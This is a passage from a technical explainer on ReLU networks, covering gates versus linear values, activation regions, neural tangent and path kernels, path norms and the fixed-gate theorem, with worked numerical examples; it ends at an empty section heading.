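# Gates and values in ReLU networks: which units switch on, what the weights compute, and where the learned information lies

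## A ReLU unit as a gate applied to a linear value

An artificial neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds up the products, adds an adjustable offset called a bias, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. Training changes the weights and biases in many small steps, usually by gradient descent, until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones.

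The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is one of the simplest non-linear functions in wide use: it leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU unit is therefore either on or off for a given input, and a network of such units combines these switches with linear arithmetic. Researchers disagree about whether the switches or the arithmetic hold what a trained network has learned. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, point out that modern networks rarely use ReLU and usually have smooth relatives such as GELU and SiLU instead. Those functions shrink a negative sum without removing it, so the on/off description, which is exact for ReLU, is only approximate for them.

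### One weight vector in two places

Write q for the sum a unit computes before its ReLU applies, its pre-activation. For an input x, a weight vector w and a bias b, q = w·x + b, where w·x is the inner product (multiply matching entries and add). The unit outputs max(q, 0), which Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, write as a product:

max(q, 0) = q · 1{q > 0}

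The second factor, the gate, equals 1 when q is above zero and 0 otherwise. For example, if a unit has w = (2, −1) and no bias, the input (3, 1) gives q = 5, so the gate is 1 and the unit outputs 5. The input (1, 3) gives q = −1, so the gate is 0 and the unit outputs 0.

Since q contains w, the same weight vector appears in both factors. It determines which inputs get through and how large the output is for those inputs. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (*Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, 2019) doubted that this sharing has a strong theoretical justification and proposed a unit with one weight vector for the gate and another for the linear value. In their networks the gate vectors are random and fixed, and training changes only the linear weights, which makes these networks simpler to analyse than ReLU networks.

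The gate and the linear value respond differently to a change in w. Doubling w and b doubles every output of the unit but flips no gate, because the gate depends only on which side of the boundary q = 0 an input falls. The gate is a step function, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, and the gradient with respect to w comes entirely through q. In an ordinary ReLU network, gates change as a by-product of correcting the unit's value on inputs for which it is on. A training step changes w to make that correction, which also shifts the boundary, and some inputs end up on the other side.

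### From one unit to the whole network

Collect the weights of layer 1 in a matrix W₁ and its biases in a vector b₁, and likewise for later layers. Let G₁(x) be the diagonal matrix with the gates of layer 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by G₁(x) keeps the pre-activations of the units that are on and wipes out the rest. A network with two hidden layers (layers between input and output) then reads

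f(x) = W₃ G₂(x) ( W₂ G₁(x) ( W₁x + b₁ ) + b₂ ) + b₃

and *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) gives the same form for any depth. The weight matrices are the same for every input. Everything non-linear about the network is in the G's. So hold the gates fixed at their values for one input and multiply out:

f(x) = Ax + c, with A = W₃G₂W₂G₁W₁ and c = W₃G₂W₂G₁b₁ + W₃G₂b₂ + b₃

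However deep the network, one matrix and one offset remain. This pair is the collapsed affine map ("affine" means linear plus a constant).

Suppose a ReLU network has two hidden layers of two units each. The first layer has pre-activations 2x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + x₂, with outputs h₁ and h₂. The second has pre-activations h₁ + h₂ − 1 and −h₁ + 3h₂, with outputs k₁ and k₂, and the network returns 2k₁ + 7k₂ + 1. For the input (3, 1), the first unit in each layer is on and the second is off, and the network returns 9. Only the units that are on contribute, so the collapsed map is 2(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + 1 = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, which also gives 9. For the input (1, 3), the first unit of layer 1 is off and the other three are on, and the collapsed map is −23x₁ + 23x₂ − 1. The weights are the same in both cases, but the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are very different because different units are on.

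The list of all gates for one input is its gate pattern. In the example, the input (3, 1) has the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 3) has the pattern (0, 1, 1, 1). All inputs with the same gate pattern form an activation region. The region containing (3, 1) is the wedge of the plane where x₂ ≤ x₁ and 2x₁ − x₂ > 1, and the network computes 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 everywhere in it. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that activation regions are convex. This is because, once the earlier gates are fixed, each further gate adds one linear inequality on x, and the points that satisfy a set of linear inequalities form a convex set.

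Alongside the same proof, Hanin and Rolnick show that activation regions can differ from linear regions (areas on which the network computes one linear function), although many papers treat the two as the same. Each gate pattern determines one linear map, but several patterns can share the same map. If every unit in some layer is off, for instance, the output is constant, and gates in earlier layers can flip without affecting it.

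A network with three layers of 20 units has 60 gates, which have more than a billion billion possible on/off patterns, though the network may not use them all. Hanin and Rolnick prove, under fairly mild conditions on random weights, that the average number of regions grows no faster than the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension, whatever the depth. They also counted regions on two-dimensional slices through the input space of networks learning to read handwritten digits. The count started near half the square of the number of units, which is 1,800 for 60 units, and changed little over 20 passes through the data. The gates may still have changed, because training can move the boundaries between regions without changing the number of regions.

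*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) notes that within one region the matrix A is also the network's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input coordinate. One backward pass per output therefore recovers A for a given input. Listing the maps for all regions is infeasible in a network of practical size. With the gates fixed, the output is affine in x, but *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that it is a polynomial in all the weights together, with degree equal to the number of layers. Each of its highest-degree terms multiplies one weight from every layer along a single route through units that are on.

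### Kernels, and networks too wide to change their gates

Much of the theory about gates uses the language of kernels. A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how alike they are. More exactly, it computes the inner product of two feature vectors, one for each input. The plainest example is x·x′ itself. Kernel regression predicts the value at a new input by adding up its similarities to the n training examples, each with a coefficient:

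f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ), with α = H⁻¹y

Here H is the matrix of similarities between training examples, and y is the vector of their labels. Fitting the data determines the coefficients but doesn't change the similarity measure, which does not depend on the labels.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, attached a kernel of this sort to neural networks. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, takes as the feature vector of x the gradient of the network's output at x with respect to all the weights, and returns the inner product of two such gradients. Suppose a small gradient step pushes up the output at x′. The NTK gives the amount by which the output at x rises with it, per unit of step. It thus governs how learning about one example spills over to another, and Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, write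 the whole course of training on a squared error in terms of it:

du/dt = −H(t)(u − y)

with u the network's current outputs on the training set and H(t) the table of NTK values at time t. In an ordinary network H(t) drifts as the weights move. As the layers grow infinitely wide, it stops drifting, and training arrives at the answer that kernel regression with the NTK would give. Arora and colleagues prove a version of this for networks of finite but very large width.

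The connection to gates is clearest with a single hidden layer. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, train only the first layer of such a network and find that its kernel is

H(x, x′) = (x·x′) × (share of hidden units that are on for both x and x′)

The first factor depends only on the data, so this kernel can change only if gates change. At random initialization, the second factor depends on the angle θ between the inputs. A randomly oriented boundary separates them with probability θ/π, so the expected share of units that are on for both inputs is (1 − θ/π)/2. This is one half for inputs pointing the same way, a quarter for inputs at right angles, and zero for opposite inputs.

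Du and colleagues argue that few gates flip in a very wide layer because each weight vector moves only a short distance during training. If a weight vector moves by at most R, its gate on an input of length 1 can flip only if the pre-activation started within R of zero. For Gaussian starting weights, the chance of that is below 0.8R, and R shrinks like one over the square root of the number of units. The network still fits its labels because many small changes, each in a helpful direction, add up to a large change in the output. In the limit of large width, a network can therefore fit its training set perfectly with almost the same gates it had at random initialization. The proof requires an impractically large width, which grows with the sixth power of the number of examples, but in the accompanying experiment on 1,000 random points, the share of flipped gates fell as the layer widened.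 *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) relies on a similar result for deep networks close to their starting weights.

Networks used in practice don't seem to train in this regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, forced image classifiers into it by multiplying their outputs by a very large constant, so that tiny weight changes were enough to alter the predictions. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a widened version of the network VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with normal training and 61.7% in the forced regime, where on average all gates kept their initial state. Some of that gap is probably an artefact. Chizat and colleagues report that their linearized models were poorly conditioned numerically, and Arora and colleagues got 77% from the exact kernel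 of an infinitely wide convolutional network, only about 6 points below its finite counterpart. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the gates, because in a deep network the gradients that make up the kernel also contain the weights of other layers, and the regime keeps those near their starting values too. *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (2023) follows a network through training outside this regime and finds many gate changes at several stages.

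### What "information in the gates" can mean

In a ReLU network, the same weights determine both the gates and the values. Göring and colleagues make the same point about signs and magnitudes. In a deep network, a gate in a later layer also depends on how large the earlier values are. In the small network above, the inputs (3, 1) and (0.4, 0.1) have identical gates in layer 1, but the first unit there outputs 5 and 0.7 respectively. The next layer subtracts 1, so its first gate is on for (3, 1) and off for (0.4, 0.1). Dividing the network into gates and values is a choice of description, so a claim that the gates hold the information is meaningful only relative to an experiment that separates the two, not as a claim about where the numbers are stored in memory.

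Experiments do this in several ways, which measure different things. One way is to give the gates to a new learner and see what it recovers. Göring and colleagues use a classifier that compares only the signs in the last hidden layer, and in large enough networks it matches the full model. Another way is to change the gates inside the trained network and check whether accuracy falls, which tests what that network depends on. A third is to compare gates at different times to see what training changed. Chizat and colleagues compare them at the start and end of training, and *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares them between successive passes through the data.

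These measures can give very different results for a very wide network. Training has changed almost none of its gates, so by the last measure they contain no learned information. Yet flipping a large share of them at random would make the output badly wrong. A new learner trained on the gates would probably also do better than chance, because inputs at a small angle to each other share more gates even when the weights are random. Any one of these results is therefore not enough to establish whether information is "in the gates".

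There are three competing views about where a trained ReLU network's learned information lies. Lakshminarayanan and Singh hold that almost all of it is in the gates. Work by Fiat and colleagues supports the view that most of the network's performance comes from learning the linear weights, and that random gates are good enough. The third view is that neither part holds the learned information alone, because training shapes gates and values together through the weights they share.

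## Writing the output as a sum over active paths

Each coefficient of the collapsed affine map is a sum of terms, one for each path through active units from the corresponding input coordinate to the output. Writing these terms out separately makes the formula much longer, but it puts the gates in one factor and the weights in another, whereas the collapsed map mixes the two.

Start with two hidden layers, a single output and no biases. Let W₁(i, s) be the weight from input coordinate s to unit i of the first layer, W₂(j, i) the weight from there to unit j of the second layer, and W₃(j) the weight from there to the output. Let G₁(i) and G₂(j) be the gates of the two units for the input x. Going through the layers in order gives

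f(x) = Σⱼ W₃(j) G₂(j) Σᵢ W₂(j, i) G₁(i) Σₛ W₁(i, s) xₛ

and multiplying out the nested sums gives

f(x) = Σ over all s, i, j of xₛ × [G₁(i) G₂(j)] × [W₁(i, s) W₂(j, i) W₃(j)]

Each choice of s, i and j defines a path, which consists of a start coordinate and one unit in each hidden layer. The first bracket equals 1 if both gates are on, which makes the path active, and 0 otherwise. The second bracket is the path value. Further layers add more sums and factors, but the argument stays the same.

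Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, prove the identity for any ReLU network whose connections form no loops, even if its units are not arranged in layers. Their proof takes each unit after the units that feed it. The output of a unit v is its gate times a weighted sum of the outputs of the units that feed it. If the formula already holds for those units, each of their outputs can be replaced by its path sum. Every path that ends at v is a path to one of those units plus one more connection, which adds one weight and one gate. So the formula holds for v, and by repetition for the network's output. The proof also covers max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several numbers. A path through a max-pooling unit stays active only if it comes through the largest input.

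Lakshminarayanan and Singh collect the terms into two vectors with one entry per path. The neural path feature (NPF) of an input x, written φ(x), holds for each path its input coordinate times the product of its gates. The neural path value (NPV), written v, holds the product of the weights. The output is their inner product:

f(x) = φ(x) · v

This looks like a linear model with features φ(x) and coefficients v, but both vectors change during training, whereas an ordinary linear model's features stay fixed. The NPV changes continuously with the weights, while φ(x) stays constant until a gate flips for x, and then jumps. The inner product of two inputs' NPFs is the neural path kernel, on which Lakshminarayanan and Singh base their argument for the importance of the gates.

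### A worked example

Our example network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and no biases. The first layer has pre-activations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with outputs h₁ and h₂. The second has pre-activations h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂, with outputs k₁ and k₂, and the network returns k₁ − k₂. As before, a gate counts as off when its pre-activation is exactly zero. This choice doesn't affect the output, because the gate multiplies zero either way.

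For the input P = (2, 1), the first layer outputs 3 and 1, the second outputs 4 and 2, and the network returns 2. All four gates are on. For Q = (1, 2), the first layer's pre-activations are 3 and −1, so h₂ is off. Both second-layer units then output 3, and the network returns 0. The network has eight paths:

| Path | Path value | NPF entry for P | Contribution for P | NPF entry for Q | Contribution for Q |
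|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ → k₁ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ → h₁ → k₂ | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| x₁ → h₂ → k₁ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ → h₂ → k₂ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ → h₁ → k₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ → h₁ → k₂ | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| x₂ → h₂ → k₁ | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ → h₂ → k₂ | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 0 |

Each coefficient of the collapsed map is the sum of the values of the active paths that start at that input coordinate. For P, the four paths from x₁ add up to 2 and the four from x₂ add up to −2, so the map is 2x₁ − 2x₂. For Q, only the four paths through h₁ are active, and both coefficients are zero. The path values are the same for both inputs. If all gates were always on, the network would compute 2x₁ − 2x₂ for every input and return −2 for Q.

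The four paths through h₁ also cancel for P, because h₁ adds the same amount to k₁ and k₂, and the output is their difference. Raising h₁ from 3 to 3.1 therefore leaves the output at 2. So a path can be active while other paths cancel its effect on the output. Setting h₁ to zero, however, would turn k₂ off and change the output to 1.

The maps in different regions can't vary independently, because they are all built from the same path values. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* derives the resulting polynomial equations that the outputs have to satisfy. The path values can't vary independently either. In the table, the two paths from x₁ and x₂ through h₂ and k₁ have values in the ratio 1 to −1, and so do the two through h₂ and k₂. No choice of weights could make these ratios differ, since both equal the ratio of the two weights into h₂.

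### Biases and skip connections

Lakshminarayanan and Singh leave biases out of their networks. We can include biases by letting paths start at units with biases as well as at input coordinates. The value of a path that starts at a unit is that unit's bias times the weights along the path, its gates begin with that unit's gate, and 1 replaces the input coordinate.

The example network with biases from the introduction has the collapsed map 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 around the input (3, 1), where only the first unit of each hidden layer is on. The path from x₁ has value 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, and the path from x₂ has value −1 × 1 × 2 = −2. The second-layer unit has a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 2, so the path from its bias has value −1 × 2 = −2. The output's bias of 1 is a path with no weights. These two bias paths add up to the constant term, −1.

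Gonon and colleagues also describe an equivalent construction that adds an input always equal to 1 and connects it to every unit, with the unit's old bias as the weight. Most of these connections jump over one or more layers, so in terms of paths, a bias is a kind of skip connection.

A skip connection carries a layer's output past one or more later layers and adds it back in after them. The old paths remain, and the connection creates shorter ones that pass through fewer gates. Suppose the network in the worked example gets a connection of weight 1 from h₁ directly to the output. This creates one new path from each of the two input coordinates, and each path has a single gate. For Q, the new paths contribute 1 and 2, so the output rises from 0 to 3. A connection from an input coordinate directly to the output would create a path with no gates, which is active for every input.

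Residual networks (ResNets) have a skip connection around every small block of layers. A path can go through each block or around it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ routes, most of them much shorter than the full depth. Veit and colleagues suggested that such networks behave like an ensemble of shallower ones. In *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021), Martens, Ballard and colleagues cite this as a possible reason why skip connections speed up the training of very deep networks.

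### Far more paths than weights

Suppose a network has d_in input coordinates and d − 1 hidden layers of w units each. A path starts at one of the d_in coordinates and passes through one of the w units in each hidden layer, so d_in × w^(d−1) paths lead to each output. For the worked network this is 2 × 2² = 8.

*Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) gives path counts for networks of realistic size. One network has three hidden layers of 500 units and classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 pixel values each. It has 3,072 × 500³, or 384 billion, paths to each of its ten outputs and 3.84 trillion in total, but only about two million weights and biases. Storing one four-byte number per path would take roughly 15 terabytes.

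This is a small network by current standards. ResNet-18, with 18 layers, has about 2 × 10⁵³ paths for an image of the same size. The number of paths depends far more on depth than on the number of weights. VGG-16 has 138 million weights and biases and about 6 × 10⁵⁴ paths, while the deeper ResNet-50 has 26 million weights and biases and about 3 × 10¹³⁶ paths.

So nobody lists the paths, and for most purposes there is no need to, because matrix multiplication sums over every intermediate unit. The entry of W₃G₂W₂G₁W₁ for an input coordinate is exactly the sum of the values of the active paths that start there. This takes little computation because paths that reach the same unit share everything after it, and the matrix product computes that part only once. In the worked network with all gates on, the first two layers combine to give k₁ = 2x₁ and k₂ = 2x₂, and one subtraction then gives the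 output.

The same trick gives other totals over paths. If every weight is set to 1, the input is all ones, and there are no biases, the output is the number of paths. If every weight is instead replaced with its absolute value, the output is the sum of the absolute path values. Nothing negative occurs in such a pass, so all gates that matter are on. Gonon and colleagues point out that max pooling would give the wrong total because it keeps one term and drops the rest, so they replace it with addition for this computation. Layerwise products can't be used to rank individual paths or identify which ones cancel.

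### Different weights, same paths

Suppose we multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c. The unit's gate stays the same, and its output becomes c times as large. Dividing the outgoing weights cancels that factor, so later units receive the same inputs as before and their gates don't change either. The weight of every path that passes through the unit or starts at its bias is multiplied by c and divided by c, so it stays the same. The weights of all other paths are unaffected.

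In the worked network, for example, h₁ could have incoming weights of 10 and 10 and outgoing weights of 0.1 and 0.1. For P it would output 30 instead of 3, but nothing in the table would change. Each hidden unit has its own c, which can be any positive number, so infinitely many weight settings give the same gates, path values and function. The size of an individual weight therefore means little by itself.

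Path values alone don't determine the gates. Take a network with one input, one hidden unit, an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b. With a = b = 1, the network returns x for positive x and 0 otherwise. With a = b = −1, it returns x for negative x and 0 otherwise. The path value is ab = 1 in both cases, but the gate is on for positive x in the first network and for negative x in the second, because the gate depends on the sign of a, which can't be recovered from the product. According to Gonon and colleagues, the path values together with the signs of all the weights are enough to determine the function.

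### What researchers have used paths for

One early approach is path-weight analysis, associated with David Balduzzi. Martens and colleagues discuss in an appendix how it relates to approximations of a network's kernel. They also cite a 2017 method by Balduzzi and colleagues as an earlier attempt to train very deep networks without skip connections.

Another line of work began in 2015, when Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro used the path norm to bound how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. The simplest version of this norm is the sum of the absolute path values. This sum also limits how steep the function can be. If no input coordinate changes by more than ε, the output changes by at most ε times the sum. Their generalization bound contained a factor of 2 to the power of the depth and covered networks with one output and no biases.

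An older measure of a network's size multiplies together a norm of each weight matrix. This product can be very large even if the network always returns zero. For example, some hidden units might have large incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, while the rest have zero incoming weights and large outgoing weights. Each matrix then has a large norm, but every path includes a zero weight, so the path norm is zero. Gonon and colleagues prove that the path norm never exceeds the corresponding product of norms, and that a suitable rescaling makes the two equal.

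They also extend the path norm to networks with biases, skip connections, pooling and many outputs, and prove a bound that grows roughly as the square root of depth. This made it possible to test the idea on networks used in practice. For ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, the bound would be informative if the path norm were at most about 10, but the measured value was 1.3 × 10³⁰.

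Pruning lowers the path norm, but not nearly enough. Gonon and colleagues repeatedly removed small weights and retrained, which lowered the path norm to about 10¹⁷ after 19 rounds. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned networks were more accurate on test images than the original, so a network can be accurate with a path norm below 10³⁰.

Part of the problem is that the path norm ignores the gates. Gonon and colleagues note that their bound assumes the worst case, in which every input activates every path, and they suggest that a bound using the average activity of paths could be tighter. The path norm also takes absolute values, so paths of opposite sign cannot cancel. In the worked network, the path norm is 8, while the steepest slope in any region, measured the same way, is 4. All gates are on in that region, so the whole difference comes from cancellation. Nobody has separated the two effects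 for ResNet-18, so it would be premature to treat the 30 orders of magnitude as a measure of how much the gates matter.

Lebeurrier and colleagues use paths to speed up training, starting from the fact that gradient descent changes rescaled copies of a network at different rates. In the network with one hidden unit, the function depends on the path value ab as long as the signs of a and b don't change. But gradient descent updates a and b, so ab changes at a rate proportional to a² + b². This factor is 2 when a = b = 1 and about 100 when a = 0.1 and b = 10, although both networks start with the same path value and compute the same function.

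For a larger network, the number a² + b² becomes a table with one row and one column per path, which Lebeurrier and colleagues call the path kernel. Its entries record how strongly a gradient step that acts on one path value also moves another, which happens whenever two paths share weights. (The name is unfortunate. The neural path kernel compares inputs, and this one compares paths.) With the path kernel written as K, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) splits into a part with gates and a part without:

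NTK(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀ K φ(x′)

This follows from f(x) = φ(x) · v, because a small change in the weights affects the output only through v as long as no gate flips. If K were the identity matrix, all path values would move independently and at the same rate, and the NTK would equal the neural path kernel. This can't hold exactly in a network with more paths than weights, because the weights can't move all the path values independently.

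The method, PathCond, rescales the network once before training to bring K as close as possible to a multiple of the identity, by a measure that depends on K's eigenvalues. It doesn't need to build K, because a much smaller table with one row per weight has the same non-zero eigenvalues. PathCond uses only the diagonal of that smaller table, which a single backward pass provides. It then solves a convex problem to find one scale factor per hidden unit. Solving this problem took between 22% and 103% as long as one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data.

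Fully connected CIFAR-10 networks reached 99% training accuracy up to 1.5 times faster with PathCond than with ordinary starting weights. The gain was largest with three hidden layers and smaller in deeper networks. On a convolutional network, the best test accuracy was 80% with PathCond, compared with 77% for both ordinary training and a competing method that rescales at every step. These runs used plain stochastic gradient descent with a small fixed learning rate, and for the fully connected networks the advantage shrank as the learning rate increased. Lebeurrier and colleagues leave for future work combining PathCond with Adam, a widely used optimizer that adapts its step size to each weight.

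Right after rescaling, the two versions of a network have identical gates and path values for every input, and they diverge only once training starts. Gates and path values therefore completely describe what a network computes at a given moment, but what it learns from the next example also depends on how each path value is divided among the weights on that path.

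## The view that the gates hold most of what is learned

For a given input, only the weights along active paths contribute to a ReLU network's output. Lakshminarayanan and Singh call this part of the network the active sub-network and treat it as the network's memory of that input. Before training, each input switches on a random sub-network, which produces a random output. They describe learning as "rewiring" the paths. As gradient descent changes the weights, gates flip, and each input ends up switching on a sub-network shaped by training.

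In the usual account of deep learning, each layer computes more abstract features than the one before, and the last layer applies a linear model to them. A NeurIPS reviewer asked Lakshminarayanan and Singh whether learning the gates was just this feature learning measured differently. They replied that networks with frozen random gates still learn features in their hidden layers, because the weights change, but classify photographs less accurately than networks with learned gates. Feature learning in the ordinary sense therefore can't explain the difference. The reviewer accepted this answer. But in an ordinary ReLU network, the hidden features change partly because gates flip, so the two accounts overlap.

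To turn the idea of a remembered sub-network into mathematics, Lakshminarayanan and Singh measure how far the sub-networks of two inputs coincide.

### Counting shared paths

The neural path kernel (NPK) is the inner product of two inputs' neural path features. Write A(x, p) for the product of the gates on path p, and s(p) for the coordinate where the path starts. Then

NPK(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′) = Σ over all paths p of x_s(p) × x′_s(p) × A(x, p) × A(x′, p)

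The last two factors multiply to 1 if the path is active for both inputs and to 0 otherwise. So each coordinate s contributes x_s × x′_s once for every path that starts there and is active for both. In a fully connected network, every coordinate feeds every unit of the first layer, and no gate acts on the coordinates themselves. The number of shared active paths is therefore the same for every coordinate. Call it Λ(x, x′), and it comes out of the sum:

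NPK(x, x′) = (x · x′) × Λ(x, x′)

The first factor compares the raw inputs and never changes during training. The second depends only on the gates.

Computing Λ doesn't require a list of paths. To build a path that is active for both inputs, pick one unit in each hidden layer that is on for both. Any choice in one layer can go with any choice in the next, because every unit connects to every unit of the following layer. With n₁ units of layer 1 on for both inputs, n₂ units of layer 2, and so on through the d − 1 hidden layers,

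Λ(x, x′) = n₁ × n₂ × … × n_(d−1)

For the CIFAR-10 network with 384 billion paths to each output, this takes three counts and two multiplications.

In the worked network without biases, all four gates are on for P = (2, 1), and every gate except h₂'s is on for Q = (1, 2). A third input, R = (−1, −2), points the opposite way from Q. Its first-layer pre-activations are −3 and 1, so h₁ is off and h₂ outputs 1. The second-layer pre-activations are 1 and −1, so k₁ is on and k₂ is off.

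| Pair | Inner product of inputs | Layer 1 units on for both | Layer 2 units on for both | NPK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and P | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| P and Q | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| P and R | −4 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Q and R | −5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Q and R have a large negative inner product, but their NPK is zero. Both switch on k₁, but Q reaches it through h₁ and R through h₂, so no whole path is active for both. The path count is never negative, so the gates can shrink or remove a similarity but can't reverse its sign. The gates also tend to make inputs less alike. The cosine similarity of P and Q (their inner product divided by the product of their lengths) is 0.8, while the same ratio computed from the NPK is 8/√(20 × 10), or about 0.57.

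Lakshminarayanan and Singh use an artificial task to show what gates can do when the inputs carry no information. They train a network on 200 examples whose input is always 1 and whose labels are random numbers between −1 and 1. An ordinary network would return the same value for every example. In theirs, each example has its own fixed gate pattern, drawn by switching each gate on with probability one half. Because every input is 1, the NPK reduces to the path count. The average overlap between two examples, as a fraction of an example's overlap with itself, is 1/2 with one hidden layer, 1/4 with two and 1/128 with seven. As this fraction shrinks, adjusting the output for one example disturbs the others less, and the labels become easier to fit.

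With 25 units per layer, training sped up with depth up to a depth of 8 and then slowed. With 500 units, it sped up to a depth of 12. Lakshminarayanan and Singh attribute the slowdown to random variation, which moves the actual kernel far from its average in a deep, narrow network. The task is pure memorization and can't test generalization, because a new example would have no gate pattern until someone sampled one.

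### Do the overlaps change with training?

If training rewires sub-networks usefully, inputs with the same label should come to share more paths. Lakshminarayanan and Singh cite an earlier sign of this from Srivastava and colleagues (2014), who plotted the gate patterns of trained networks and found them much more alike for examples of the same class than for examples of different classes.

Their own test uses the NPK. They trained a network with 100 units per hidden layer to distinguish handwritten 4s from 7s, with labels of −1 and 1. At various times during training they computed the table H of NPK values for 200 examples, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and from it the number

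ν = yᵀH⁻¹y

where y is the vector of labels. This quantity comes from the theory of kernel regression, where it measures how large the coefficients of a function must be to fit the labels. It is small when inputs that the kernel counts as similar tend to have the same label, and some bounds on the error on new data grow with it. In the experiment ν fell as training went on. The images' inner products stayed the same throughout, so the fall has to come from the path counts.

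This is fairly direct evidence that training aligns the gates with the labels, at least on an easy two-class problem. But the path values were changing at the same time, so it doesn't show how much of the network's accuracy depends on that alignment.

### How path overlap enters training

The NPK compares what is active for two inputs. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) also depends on the weights, and the factorization from the previous section separates the two influences:

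NTK(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀ V φ(x′)

V is the table that Lebeurrier and colleagues later called the path kernel. Lakshminarayanan and Singh, who derived the formula in 2020, call it the value tangent kernel. Its entry for paths p and p′ is

V(p, p′) = Σ over weights θ of (∂v(p)/∂θ) × (∂v(p′)/∂θ)

Here v(p) is the path value. The derivative of a path value with respect to one of its weights is the product of the path's other weights, and it is zero for a weight that the path doesn't use. V contains no gates, so a network with the same weights and every gate permanently on would have the same table.

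The gates therefore affect the NTK only through the two outer factors, so V can't make the NTK distinguish inputs that the path features don't distinguish. On any training set, the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK is at most the smallest eigenvalue of the NPK times the largest eigenvalue of V. The NTK's smallest eigenvalue determines how fast the slowest part of the error shrinks.

*Deep Gated Networks* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, gives an extreme example in which a network without biases is trained on two points, x with label 1 and 2x with label −1. Doubling the input doubles every pre-activation and flips no gate, so φ(2x) = 2φ(x). The NPK and the NTK of this pair each have an eigenvalue of zero. Training cannot fit both labels, because the network's output for 2x is always twice its output for x.

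### The fixed-gate theorem

V can't be an exact multiple of the identity matrix when there are more paths than weights. But in their main theorem, Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that V behaves like one in a very wide network with suitably random weights, so path overlap alone determines how training on one input affects the output for another.

The theorem concerns a deep gated network, which is a pair of networks of the same shape. The gating network receives the input and computes gates in the usual way. The value network receives the same input and has its own weights, but takes its gates from the gating network. Each unit in the value network multiplies its pre-activation by the corresponding gate, whether that pre-activation is positive or negative. Lakshminarayanan and Singh freeze the gating network and train only the value network.

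They assume that each value weight starts at +σ or −σ with equal probability, independently of all the other value weights and of the gates. They also let σ shrink in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the number of units per hidden layer. Then, for a network with d layers of weights, as w grows,

NTK of the value network → d σ^(2(d−1)) × NPK

The proof starts by writing the NTK as a sum over pairs of paths, with one path for each input. Because the gates are independent of the value weights, the path features are constant when we average over these weights, so only V needs averaging.

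Two different paths that share a weight θ must differ in some other layer. In that layer, the product of their derivatives contains one weight from each path. Those two weights are independent and each averages to zero, so every term that pairs different paths also averages to zero.

That leaves each path paired with itself. A path's derivative with respect to one of its weights is the product of the other d − 1 weights. Each weight is +σ or −σ, so the square of this product is always σ^(2(d−1)). Summing over the path's d weights gives the factor d, and summing the path features over the remaining paths gives the NPK.

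This average is exact at any width. In the worked network, d is 3 and every weight is 1 or −1, so σ is 1. If we keep its gates but give the value weights random signs, the average NTK is three times the NPK: 60 for P with itself, 24 for P and Q, and 0 for Q and R. A single draw of signs can give values far from these averages.

Greater width brings a single draw closer to the average. The proof squares the sum, which produces terms with four paths each. The terms that add variance come from pairs of paths that meet at a hidden unit and exchange their later segments there. In a wide layer of w units, two given paths rarely pass through the same unit, so these terms are a small part of the total. The resulting variance bound is proportional to d³/w, which also explains why great depth causes trouble in the memorization task.

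The standard theory of very wide networks implies that training such a value network gives the same predictions as kernel regression with the NPK. The gates affect these predictions only through the path counts, so two gating networks with entirely different weights would lead to the same predictions if they produced the same counts for every pair of inputs.

The theorem needs an infinitely wide value network, but the gates can come from an ordinary trained network of modest size. Lakshminarayanan and Singh copy each gate m times to fill a value network m times as wide. This multiplies the number of shared units in each layer by m, and dividing σ by √m cancels this growth. As m increases, the NTK tends to the same multiple of the original NPK. The theorem therefore describes, in principle, what a wide value network could do with the gates of a real trained network.

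### Layer order, convolution and skip connections

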